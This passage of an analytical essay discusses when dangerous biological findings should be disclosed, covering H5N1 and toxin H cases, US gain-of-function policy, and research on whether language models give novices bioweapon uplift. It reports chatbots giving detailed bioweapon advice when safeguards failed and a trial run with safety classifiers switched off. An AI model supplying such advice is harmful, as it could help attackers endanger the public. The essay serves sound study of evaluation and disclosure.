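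By the same reasoning, information that reduces the uncertainty is very valuable. Getting it can be difficult, because the experiment that would settle how dangerous something is may be one that nobody should do.

Bakerlee and Alexanian advise against brainstorming even in small groups that are careful about secrecy, because it is hard to know whom to trust. They mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, an army scientist whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters but who died before any trial. They are much less worried about ordinary laboratory work. Most life sciences research has some potential for misuse, and they tell a student whose project is about as risky as the typical thesis not to panic.

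They think specific threats seldom change anyone's plans, partly because past weapons programmes and published experiments were mostly enough for them to set their own priorities. Some senior people disagree. *Anonymous answers*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects the views of eleven biosecurity specialists from governments, foundations, universities and companies. One says it is very hard to set priorities without a detailed model of the problem, and harder still for junior staff, who hear even less. Another avoids deliberately thinking up bad outcomes and doesn't consider it part of the job.

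Each view could be right for a different job. Someone designing a drug needs to know about a particular pathogen, but someone choosing between better ventilation and better masks probably doesn't.

### Whom to tell

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among mammals in his laboratory. H5N1 often kills the people it infects but had not evolved to spread reliably between them. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, did a different experiment and also concluded that the virus could become transmissible among humans.

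Conference delegates heard about Fouchier's result before any security body had considered it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, then reviewed the two papers and recommended against publishing them as they stood. US and Dutch officials met repeatedly, along with the World Health Organization and influenza researchers. The Dutch government tried to use its export controls, which usually restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. Scientists observed a moratorium on this type of research.

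Both papers came out in 2012, and the moratorium later mostly ended. The dispute's more lasting result was a set of policies for vetting proposed experiments before the US government funded them, which in effect moved the decision to before the research was done.

The two sides never resolved the argument about publication itself. Opponents said the scientists had created a risk, and that the viruses' genetic sequences would make it much easier for someone to build a damaging strain. Supporters said people who monitor bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. All of the mutations already occurred in natural strains, though not all in the same one, so the virus might have been evolving toward that combination anyway.

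H5N1 is deadly enough to make both sides' worries reasonable. Lewis and colleagues cite 860 confirmed human cases between 2003 and 2018, of which 454 were fatal. They give the death rate as 58%, but their numbers work out to 53%. The true rate is probably lower, since mild cases are less likely to reach a laboratory. But the 1918 pandemic killed at least 50 million people with a death rate of about 2.5%.

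Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the hostile parties. Disclosing less hinders a human attacker but helps the natural virus, because fewer people can watch for it. One compromise would be to give details of the mutations only to the laboratories that monitor influenza, but those laboratories are spread across many countries. Someone would have to decide which of them to trust, and a long list of recipients would be hard to keep secure.

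Bakerlee and Alexanian advise newcomers who find something dangerous to consult senior people in biosecurity before acting, and to leave the dangerous details out of the first message. The two sides can then arrange a phone call or another secure way to talk. Another specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours asks whether the information is needed to inspire action, whether the listener has the power to act, and whether the listener can be discreet. If any answer is no, this person thinks hard before saying anything, and often asks trusted colleagues first.

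Such advice works best for people who already know whom to call. A government specialist says that officials can pass a finding to people able to change policy, but that academics struggle to handle sensitive information and someone should create safe routes for them. In computer security, a finder with no contacts can look up the vendor's reporting address or write to CERT/CC. A biologist without contacts may have to choose between staying silent and submitting the finding to a journal.

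### How much detail to write down

Botulinum toxin is a nerve poison that certain bacteria produce. Scientists knew of seven types, labelled A to G, and had antitoxins that worked against them. In 2013 a research team reported an eighth, which they called type H. The team wrote in two papers that the new type's genetic sequence differed substantially from those of the other seven and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it.

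Biologists normally put sequences in a public database when they publish. The researchers worried that this sequence would help someone obtain the toxin, so they asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* for permission to publish without doing so. The journal agreed, citing the lack of an antitoxin. Readers learned a good deal about an apparently untreatable toxin, but they didn't get its sequence.

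Restricting the sequence looks responsible, but the sequence would also have helped people develop a treatment. Lewis and colleagues say the restriction severely limited how many groups could work on one.

When other laboratories obtained samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted both original claims. A 2016 paper by Maslanka and colleagues described the toxin as a hybrid, with regions similar to types A and F. It also reported that the antitoxin for type A neutralised the toxin, which meant a treatment had existed all along. The journal had allowed the researchers to withhold the sequence because of a mistake that outsiders could not easily catch without the sequence or the bacterium.

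It isn't clear how much the secrecy delayed the correction, which appeared about two years after the original papers. Repeating laboratory work takes time even when everything is shared. Nor does the case show that the researchers should have posted the sequence online at once, since they believed there was no treatment. But the independent check of toxin H came only after the announcement. The researchers could have given samples to several independent laboratories before publishing and asked them to test the antitoxins, just as a software vendor reproduces a flaw before anyone announces it.

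In a commentary on the reassessment, the microbiologist Paul Keim accepted that scientists should reduce the risk of misuse, but wrote that it is "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". The only team with a sequence has a head start on the next paper and perhaps on a product, whatever its reasons for withholding it, so someone outside the team should probably decide who gets access.

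The possible harm was also smaller than in the other two cases. A toxin doesn't spread from person to person, and past weapons programmes had great difficulty distributing even very lethal ones. Lewis and colleagues think the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe. They also think the benefits of at least limited disclosure may have outweighed the risks.

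Researchers can choose among many levels of detail between publishing a sequence and saying nothing. Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest that people who want to discuss preparedness imagine a virus with a 99% death rate that spreads as easily as measles, without speculating about the biology that would make it so. They are comfortable saying that some DNA synthesis companies screen orders poorly, but would not publish a list of which companies. Both examples give policymakers enough detail to understand the problem without doing the difficult part of an attacker's work.

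One of the anonymous specialists takes a similar view, that the field underestimates hostile people and has to talk about threats, but without giving recipes or very specific ideas. In 2004, a US National Academies report recommended making all pathogen sequences public. The specialist thinks cheaper DNA synthesis has made that advice outdated, and would no longer publish the sequences of new viruses that might cause a pandemic. A more cautious colleague complains about scientists who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it.

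Lewis and colleagues list several ways to make a published result less useful to attackers. A paper can leave out how someone might misuse its findings, or rely on jargon that professionals understand. Much laboratory skill is also tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. Lewis and colleagues concede that these barriers may weaken as science becomes more accessible. Another option is tiered access, in which everyone gets a summary and only vetted people get the sensitive details, as the Paraphrase Project later did with a gap in the screening of DNA orders.

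### Whether to publish

When several people know about the same hazard, any one of them can disclose it. Suppose ten people hold a finding that should not be published, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a chance of about 40% that at least one of them publishes. With 25 people, that chance rises to about 72%.

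This is called the unilateralist's curse. Each person in the example is careful and is right 19 times out of 20, but one mistake is enough, so the group ends up acting on the judgement of whichever member is most optimistic about the risk.

If the ten agreed to publish only when at least six of them were in favour, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall to about three in a million. Real people read the same papers and tend to make the same errors, so the 40% is too high and the three in a million much too low. Still, the comparison explains why Bakerlee and Alexanian want people to consult others before publishing even a blog post on catastrophic biological risk.

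Giving everyone a veto would cause the opposite problem. If publication were the right choice, and each of the ten had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there would be a 40% chance that somebody blocked it. Consulting people also spreads knowledge of the hazard, unless the finder can get useful advice without describing it.

Gregory Lewis, the first author of the paper on the three cases, adds that disclosure cannot be undone, whereas a person who waits can still publish later. He therefore thinks that a finder should first tell the few people who could act on the information, and turn to the public only if that fails. He also thinks it seldom makes sense to publish to get ahead of someone more reckless, unless the finder knows that person is about to publish.

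This is a good argument for telling a smaller audience first, but a weaker one for indefinite silence, because some of the damage from waiting is also permanent. If a weakness spreads through a technology while only a few people know about it, as happened with programming languages that make memory errors easy, removing it later can take far more work.

Much of the disagreement about publishing comes from different assumptions about who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues reason that if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, finders can share an easily discovered hazard widely, since those attackers probably know it already or soon will. If they are numerous and unskilled, many of them might never reach even an obvious insight on their own.

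The anonymous specialists divide along similar lines. One who favours publicity says that people able to exploit a theoretical possibility can read the scientific literature themselves, and that others will gain little from hearing about it. This person helped publicise the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, because governments were neglecting a problem that only political action could fix. Another thinks that exaggerated stories do most of the harm. In this specialist's view, a story about a garage-built weapon that could kill a billion people inspires would-be attackers, whereas an accurate account of the cost, the obstacles and the likelihood of arrest would deter them.

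One of the more cautious specialists compares biology's situation to the early 1940s, when the possibility of an atomic bomb was itself among the most closely guarded secrets. They would tell the public only when there was no other way to reach the people who need to know, and they don't want biosecurity to become a mass movement. At least four of the eleven specialists lean towards more openness, partly because they find that secrecy harms their own work, and about three lean towards more caution. The sample is small and the interviewers chose it, so these counts are weak evidence about the whole field.

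One specialist admits having no good figures on how likely malicious people are to try anything. That may be the most useful answer in the collection, because the others' conclusions depend heavily on that likelihood.

### The current rules in the United States

American policy now concentrates on the first decision, whether to do the work. The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways. Research meets the definition if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes and could also cause serious harm to society.

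The outcomes are as follows:

- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or evade detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, expects the ban to cover them too, which he welcomes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

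Research that merely might produce one of the outcomes can get federal money only after a single independent review body concludes that it falls outside the ban. Before applying for any federal grant in the life sciences, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the proposed work falls into either category. If a funded project unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules may lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

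The policy replaced the federal rules of 2024 and earlier ones from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The old rules relied largely on lists of named pathogens, but the new ones can apply to any biological agent. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* points out that a great deal now depends on whether a project carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome or merely the potential for one. Projects that carry a substantial risk are banned, while those with only the potential are subject to review. Scientists will often disagree about which category an experiment belongs in, as they did about whether the mousepox result was predictable.

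The policy is much less strict about publication. Under it, journals should consider setting up special reviews for papers on potentially dangerous work, and authors should describe their precautions if asked. A project's safety plan may include warning publishers before submitting a paper. The policy's definition of serious harm to society includes information hazards, so an agency could in principle refuse to fund an experiment because of what people would learn from it. But there is no equivalent of a disclosure deadline and no general rule about who should receive a dangerous result.

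The rules would probably have done little about toxin H, because the researchers reported a toxin they had discovered and the policy targets research that makes an agent more dangerous. The ban also does not cover purely computational work, even work that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a US list of concerns. The ban applies once someone proposes to use federal money to make the design in a laboratory.

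Privately funded research is the other large gap. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must report their privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy cannot forbid it. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in a newsletter of 17 November that the government has said new legislation is needed to stop such research nationwide.

Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance, although another passage in the policy gives them until mid-January 2027. Until the guidance and the review body are both in place, a suspension that began in 2025 continues for work the policy might cover. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the suspension affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

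The same article quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. The uncertainty comes partly from the text, which bans a category of research outright but says in a footnote that people should weigh the benefits of work that leads to medical treatments. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors on the paper about the three cases, says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a worry that the limits could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

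In August the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, proposed a separate policy on laboratory safety. It would cover all biohazards and replace guidelines on genetic engineering that date back nearly 50 years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October. The policy concerns how scientists work safely with dangerous materials, so decisions about dangerous information would stay largely with the scientists, their institutions and the journals.

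## What silence costs and how guarded claims can be checked

A government worried about an engineered pandemic might buy powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood. Equipping 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at a low price of $500 each, not including storage. The respirators last around five years, so the cost would be $8 billion a year. Whether this is worth the money depends on how likely such a pandemic is and whether cheaper masks would fail against it. But the people most worried about engineered pandemics often won't discuss those details, because they consider them information hazards.

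The example comes from a debate within effective altruism about how to govern such hazards. One reply is that advocates need not mention engineered diseases, because natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents already justify most of the same preparations, and few officials base their decisions on small chances of enormous harm anyway. This works well for a stockpile of ordinary masks but less well for the respirators, since the case for buying so many probably depends on a disease much worse than the ones officials have in mind. Advocates who give officials a milder reason than the one that convinced them also risk their credibility, because an official who notices will wonder what else they have left out.

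### What people lose when details stay secret

Outsiders can't test a claim if they aren't told what it is. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, began a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism, arguing that biology may pose less existential risk than many effective altruists suppose. Existential risks could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Thorstad wrote that he had struggled to find out what the risk from biology was supposed to be. Senior effective altruists told him the details were too hazardous to share and turned down his suggestion that a government health agency or the CIA evaluate them instead, though one said they understood his disbelief.

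Legislators can also be given claims they can't check. According to slides on the California State Assembly's website, an AI model designed a toxin expected to be more lethal than any natural one, using a biological fact that the presenter hadn't known. This matters a great deal if true, but the slides rightly omit the design, and without it a legislator can't tell whether the toxin would work or the presenter overestimated it.

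Funders have a related problem, because they need to compare biological risks with other risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, people with strong forecasting records thought engineered pathogens were about one-seventh as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists thought engineered pathogens were nearly twice as likely as nuclear war to do so. The specialists may know something they can't share, or people who worry about extinction may be more likely to become specialists, and a funder who can't see the threat models has no good way to tell which explanation is right.

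Some people do publish numbers. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of the deaths come from a rise of "somewhat more than 0.1%" in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by the post's count killed about 30 million people. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase more than three times as large, or a deadlier pandemic. Readers can check and dispute the estimate in this way without learning anything about how to make a virus.

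Newcomers usually can't make this calculation themselves, so they defer to senior people. Many then choose from a short list of projects that everyone regards as safe to discuss, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. These may well be good projects, but someone who chooses one because it raises no awkward questions about secrecy may be passing up more useful work. A junior researcher who does take on sensitive work may have nothing to show the next employer.

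Bakerlee and Alexanian don't dispute this. In their guidance, they imagine a reader complaining that all this caution seems awful for people's reasoning, and they answer, "Agreed, it's awful." They accept that it limits coordination and innovative thinking, and makes it harder for new people to figure out what is going on. They reply that the guidance is for beginners, and that the case for discussing hazards changes once somebody is well placed to use the information. That is reasonable for a reading group, but it doesn't help Thorstad, who isn't a beginner and was asking for evidence behind a claim that affects where a lot of money goes.

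Silence also leaves some defenders unprepared. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that telling selected people about a specific threat is sometimes the right way to start defensive work. But a finder can only select defenders they have thought of. In the botulinum case, nobody knows which of the groups that never saw the sequence would have had the best idea for a treatment.

Thorstad's complaint is stronger as a criticism of the process than as evidence that the risk is low. If people would refuse to give details whether their evidence was strong or weak, a listener can't infer its strength from the refusal. Thorstad therefore had no reason to raise his estimate of the risk after these conversations, but little reason to lower it either. Refusing to let a government agency look is harder to defend, because an agency that already handles secrets could have checked the claim with much less danger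 than publication. The people who refused may have worried, though, about leaks or about giving a government ideas.

In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Thorstad praised effective altruists for warning about pandemics before COVID-19 and agreed that the world still isn't prepared. But he puts the risk of extinction lower than they do, and thinks preventing malaria might therefore do more good. So the disputed details matter less to whether pandemic prevention is worthwhile than to whether it should come ahead of everything else.

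### The argument over AI and biological weapons

In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which argued that some future AI models would be too dangerous to release with open weights, partly because they might help people make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn checked every citation for the biological weapons claim and concluded that none was good evidence for it.

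1a3orn applied two tests. Under the first, substitution, a model adds to the danger only if it provides something that people couldn't easily get from a search engine or a textbook. The second is whether missing information is what stops people from making a weapon. If lack of knowledge were 0.1% of the difficulty, and materials, equipment and testing were the rest, a model that supplied all the knowledge would remove only that 0.1%. This calculation is too simple, since better advice can also save materials and prevent failed experiments, but it's fair to put the second test to anyone who wants to restrict a technology.

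The best evidence 1a3orn found came from Anthropic. After biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, the company concluded that models without safeguards could help a bad actor more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but growing fast. Anthropic published the conclusion without the data, so readers couldn't tell whether the experts had spent a similar amount of time looking for the same information with a search engine.

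Several policy papers relied on an experiment in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave worrying answers, but the experiment had no comparison group using only web search. In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, participants with some knowledge of biology questioned two versions of an open-weight model, one with its safeguards removed. The participants found some of the items on a checklist the researchers had compiled from public sources. This study had no search-only group either.

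1a3orn also noted that the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded much of this work. Perhaps the foundation wanted to know the answer and its grantees forgot to include a control group, or perhaps it wanted research to cite in support of a ban it already favoured.

One of the follow-up's authors replied in the comments. They agreed that a search control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered one but decided against it "for various reasons". They also agreed that the paper didn't show that current open models significantly increase the risk, but stood by the main claim about future models. They argued that a good model is like a cheap expert, able to explain a procedure and help when it goes wrong, which journal articles can't do. They asked whether sceptics would also bet that language models will have almost no effect on pharmaceutical research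 over the next three to ten years.

1a3orn answered that most laboratory questions are harmless on their own. Anyone can ask a closed model the same questions, so restricting open models would achieve little unless closed models also refused to teach biology. This is a decent objection to restricting open models, but in making it 1a3orn concedes that a model might be a useful tutor.

Others pointed out that the governance paper was about future models and included a footnote clarifying that it didn't claim existing ones were too risky. 1a3orn accepted that the review should have paid more attention to this, but replied that the paper's policy proposals were meant to apply now or soon. The suspicion about funding is less well supported. Someone who had spent a year and a half at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one specific project that the foundation had asked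 for, a set of case studies on standards. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute that produced a paper 1a3orn cited in support of the sceptical side.

The criticism about the missing control group still stands, because one of the study's authors accepts it. Without a comparison group, neither experiment could have shown that the models made no difference. The more serious charge, that this research was propaganda, is based on guesses about motives.

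The most useful exchange was about secret evidence. A SecureBio employee, replying to *Propaganda or Science*, wrote that people in the field are often persuaded partly by information they think is dangerous to share, and that outsiders can't make sense of the field without knowing this. The employee added that someone who misreads a secret example is still wrong, and secrecy makes the mistake harder to catch. 1a3orn agreed, and said an organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach". It should state what would change its mind, and pay trusted people who disagree with it to examine the question together. That seems to me the right standard for legislation, though an organisation warning one company about one flaw shouldn't need to do as much.

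By 2024 the sceptics had more support. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, said experts who had studied the matter more closely no longer thought language models significantly improved anyone's ability to carry out a biological attack. It called the episode a lesson in the risks of premature regulation. That December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research, found it young, often speculative and limited in its methods, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

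These findings describe the models available at the time, while the warnings were mostly about later ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that models could fill in the missing steps within two or three years. *How to solve AI biosecurity* argues that the 2024 review is now out of date, and cites transcripts obtained by the New York Times in which chatbots gave detailed advice about biological weapons. The transcripts show that safeguards failed, but not that the advice was correct or that a user couldn't have found it elsewhere, so they don't settle 1a3orn's two tests.

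By contrast, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of hands-on laboratory experience and came away thinking that biological weapons are difficult to make and that near-term AI may change this less than people expect. Experienced people can underestimate a new tool, but they know where experiments usually go wrong.

### Reviewers, written questions and hidden answers

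An organisation with a sensitive finding can show it to a few independent reviewers and publish their conclusion. The reviewers can check that the finding exists, that the evidence supports it and that the withheld details are dangerous. Outsiders still have to trust the reviewers, which is easier if at least one of them began as a sceptic. Each extra reviewer also raises the chance that someone will disclose the hazard (the unilateralist's curse), which limits how many an organisation can use.

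*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 questions for deciding what to disclose, written for researchers at RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats. The researchers answer ten of them before a project is approved, in less than half an hour. These cover whether the work is likely to reveal a new kind of hazard, create a new instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. If it might, the researchers describe who could misuse the information, how much harm that could do, and what people would lose if the center withheld it.

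Researchers answer the other 16 questions, which take about an hour, within eight weeks of the project's start or by its midpoint, whichever is sooner. They estimate the likelihood of misuse and consider whether anyone could prevent it, detect it early or trace it to the culprit. They go through both forms again before publication, in case the project has produced an unexpected hazard.

Scores from one to five for likelihood and consequences then place the project on a grid, which suggests what to do:

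| Risk group | Suggested action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish without hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

The third action is similar to the tiered access used for the Paraphrase data, except that the public gets no results. A member of the center's expert panel warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even if it is shared only with people who need to know.

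Written questions make it harder to withhold something because of a vague feeling, and a later reviewer can see which answer led to the decision. But the scores are still guesses, and the grid can hide large differences. Atanda and colleagues point out that it may put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box. For an event that would kill a million people, those chances correspond to 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. They recommend a direct calculation for unlikely but very severe events.

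The center's leaders can ask a review board of internal and outside experts for advice on difficult cases, but the leaders choose the board's members and make the final decision. The center paid for the framework partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy, though RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. None of this makes the framework bad, but an outsider with 1a3orn's suspicions would want reviewers the center hadn't picked. The framework suggests that institutions consider publishing anonymised case summaries or statistics on their reviews, which would at least show how often they withhold information.

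A larger limitation is that the questions are mostly about whether information is dangerous to release, which a board could judge correctly without checking whether the information is true. For example, only laboratory tests revealed the botulinum researchers' mistake about antitoxins.

Hashmarks are a proposed way to test an AI model's dangerous knowledge without publishing the answers. Whoever writes the test publishes each question with a code, made by running the correct answer through a hash function. The same text always gives the same code, but working backwards from the code to the text is impractical. A developer can score a model without being given the answers by running its reply to each question through the same function and checking whether the codes match.

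The test is vulnerable to guessing. If a question has a million plausible answers, an attacker can run all of them through the function and look for a match. Test authors can choose a function that takes a full second per guess, which barely slows an honest developer. A million guesses would then take one processor about 12 days, but a thousand processors could finish in 17 minutes. Long answers are harder to guess, but the codes match only if the wording is identical, so the test works best with short, standard answers, which are the easiest to attack. The published codes also let someone confirm a hunch, and the questions show what the experts consider important.

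A matching code shows that the model gave the answer in the key and that the authors haven't changed the key since publishing it. It doesn't show that the key is right or that the answer would help anyone in a laboratory.

### Testing uplift in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that last point directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They wanted to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available tools. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone as the control group that the earlier experiments had lacked.

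The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a type of virus common in gene therapy that isn't known to cause disease, so the researchers could measure the relevant skills without anyone making a dangerous agent. The participants received no instructions and had to work out a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests, were switched off. The judges didn't know which group a participant was in.

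The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had registered this measure in advance, so they couldn't pick a more favorable one after seeing the results.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The people with models also finished about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on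 a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, and the range includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

The models helped least with assembling DNA. People who used them sent in their first requests sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right things, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. A written test of biological knowledge could easily have missed this, because it wouldn't have required anyone to act on the advice.

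Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not have ruled out an important effect. If models had doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would probably have missed it. We can also infer little from it about people who already have some training, or about a team working for a year. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and they didn't attempt the later stages of making a weapon. A real attack could therefore be harder than the trial, but a determined attacker might also persist for longer than a student.

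The most obvious limitation is the models' age. They date from about two years after Amodei's testimony, near the start of the period he was worried about, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The result is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models let most novices do this work, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Researchers could repeat the same tasks with newer models and publish the comparison, again without publishing a recipe.

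Asking users how much a model helps would be cheaper, but the trial suggests their impressions are unreliable. Between weeks two and eight, people without a language model became more convinced that one would have helped, while people who had one became less convinced that it did. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

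## When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

The laboratory trial measured how much language models might help an attacker. Someone deciding whether to publish a finding also needs to know how much it would help defenders. In 2004, Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, proposed a way to compare the two. He began with the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system gets safer when outsiders can inspect it. This contradicts the military slogan that loose lips sink ships, which means that disclosure helps the enemy.

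Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his answer. Swire sorts disclosures by how much they help each side, which gives four cases:

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Much help to defenders | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell selected people |
| Little help to defenders | Public domain: secrecy achieves little | Military: keep quiet |

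An army that publishes a map of its minefields gains almost nothing and helps its enemy a great deal. In Swire's terms, Kaufman's argument is that most computer flaws belong in the open source case and most biological ones in the military case.

Swire thinks computers differ from minefields mainly because people can attack them repeatedly. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the same ideas, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but his companions hear the crash and walk around it. Secrecy therefore helps a lot against a first attack and much less against later ones. Someone who wants to break a commercial program can buy a copy and attack it thousands of times at home, so its maker should assume that attackers will find its hidden defenses.

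An attacker can't easily test whether an altered virus would spread among people, let alone thousands of times. Swire's reasoning therefore implies that secrecy should last longer in biology than in software.

CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply on a Princeton technology policy blog, argues that the writer it answers slightly missed the point of the programmers' slogan about obscurity. Cryptographers prefer secrets they can easily change, so they publish the encryption method and hide only the key, which they can replace if it leaks. A weakness in human immunity is a poor secret by this standard, since nobody can replace it after a leak. But the post acknowledges that a navy has to hide a troopship's route because it has no better option, and biosecurity is often in the same position.

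The table is also hard to fill in in practice. In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security blogger Adam Shostack (2004) praised Swire's paper but noted that it ranks things as high or low without numbers. He thought it was harder than Swire allowed to estimate how much attackers learn, and that defenders who underestimate this make bad decisions. He imagined one saying, "Oh, no, that'll take them weeks to figure out." Swire agreed in his reply that the estimate was often hard to make.

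Writing on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected much less politely to Swire's claim that computer and physical security have no necessary difference, and told him to consider not publishing the paper. Aitel pointed out that you would notice a stolen chair but might not notice that someone had hacked you. He was right about that, and defenders who can't see attacks will tend to underestimate what attackers already know, and so overestimate the value of secrecy.

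### What tips the balance

In *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe break Swire's two questions into smaller ones. The first is whether attackers would have discovered the same thing independently, in which case publishing it does little harm. That depends on who has the skill and equipment, and on how freely attackers share what they learn. They think software flaws are usually easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make.

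A rough test for publishing a weakness is whether a passer-by could notice it. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010), which studies when governments should release information that might help terrorists, compares two examples. Anyone can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals through the middle of Washington, so terrorists learn little from public discussion of it. But if an airport's detectors routinely missed some class of explosive, finding that out would take a lot of research, so the government should keep the detectors' standards secret.

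A warning helps defenders little if they already know about the problem, as they probably will when a technology has only one obvious misuse. It helps more when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders don't know which one matters.

To use a published finding, attackers must also come across it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. A paper might contain everything an attacker needs, or it might be useless without a large investment in equipment and skill. Information meant for defenders can also help attackers, because a description of how a detector works shows how to avoid it.

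Shevlane and Dafoe combine discovery and application into a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where people are skilled enough to use a finding but couldn't have made it themselves. Less skilled people can't use the finding, and more skilled people would probably have discovered it anyway. Publication adds the most danger when many hostile people are in this zone.

The range of attackers who benefit from a publication depends on the finding. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, almost all highly skilled attackers could benefit from reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the Einstein case. Unskilled attackers, known in security slang as "script kiddies", run attack programs that other people wrote. A ready-made exploit helps them, so a finder who publishes an explanation without the code can keep many of them from benefiting. This may not last,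 because a publication often leads other people to produce tools that are easier to use.

The mousepox paper was most useful to people in the zone, who had enough training to repeat the work but not enough to have thought of it. Nobody knows how many of them there were or whether any wanted to hurt others. Critics who said that anyone could have predicted the result were describing experts, who were above the zone. Most of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial were below it, and one more published paper would probably have made no difference to them.

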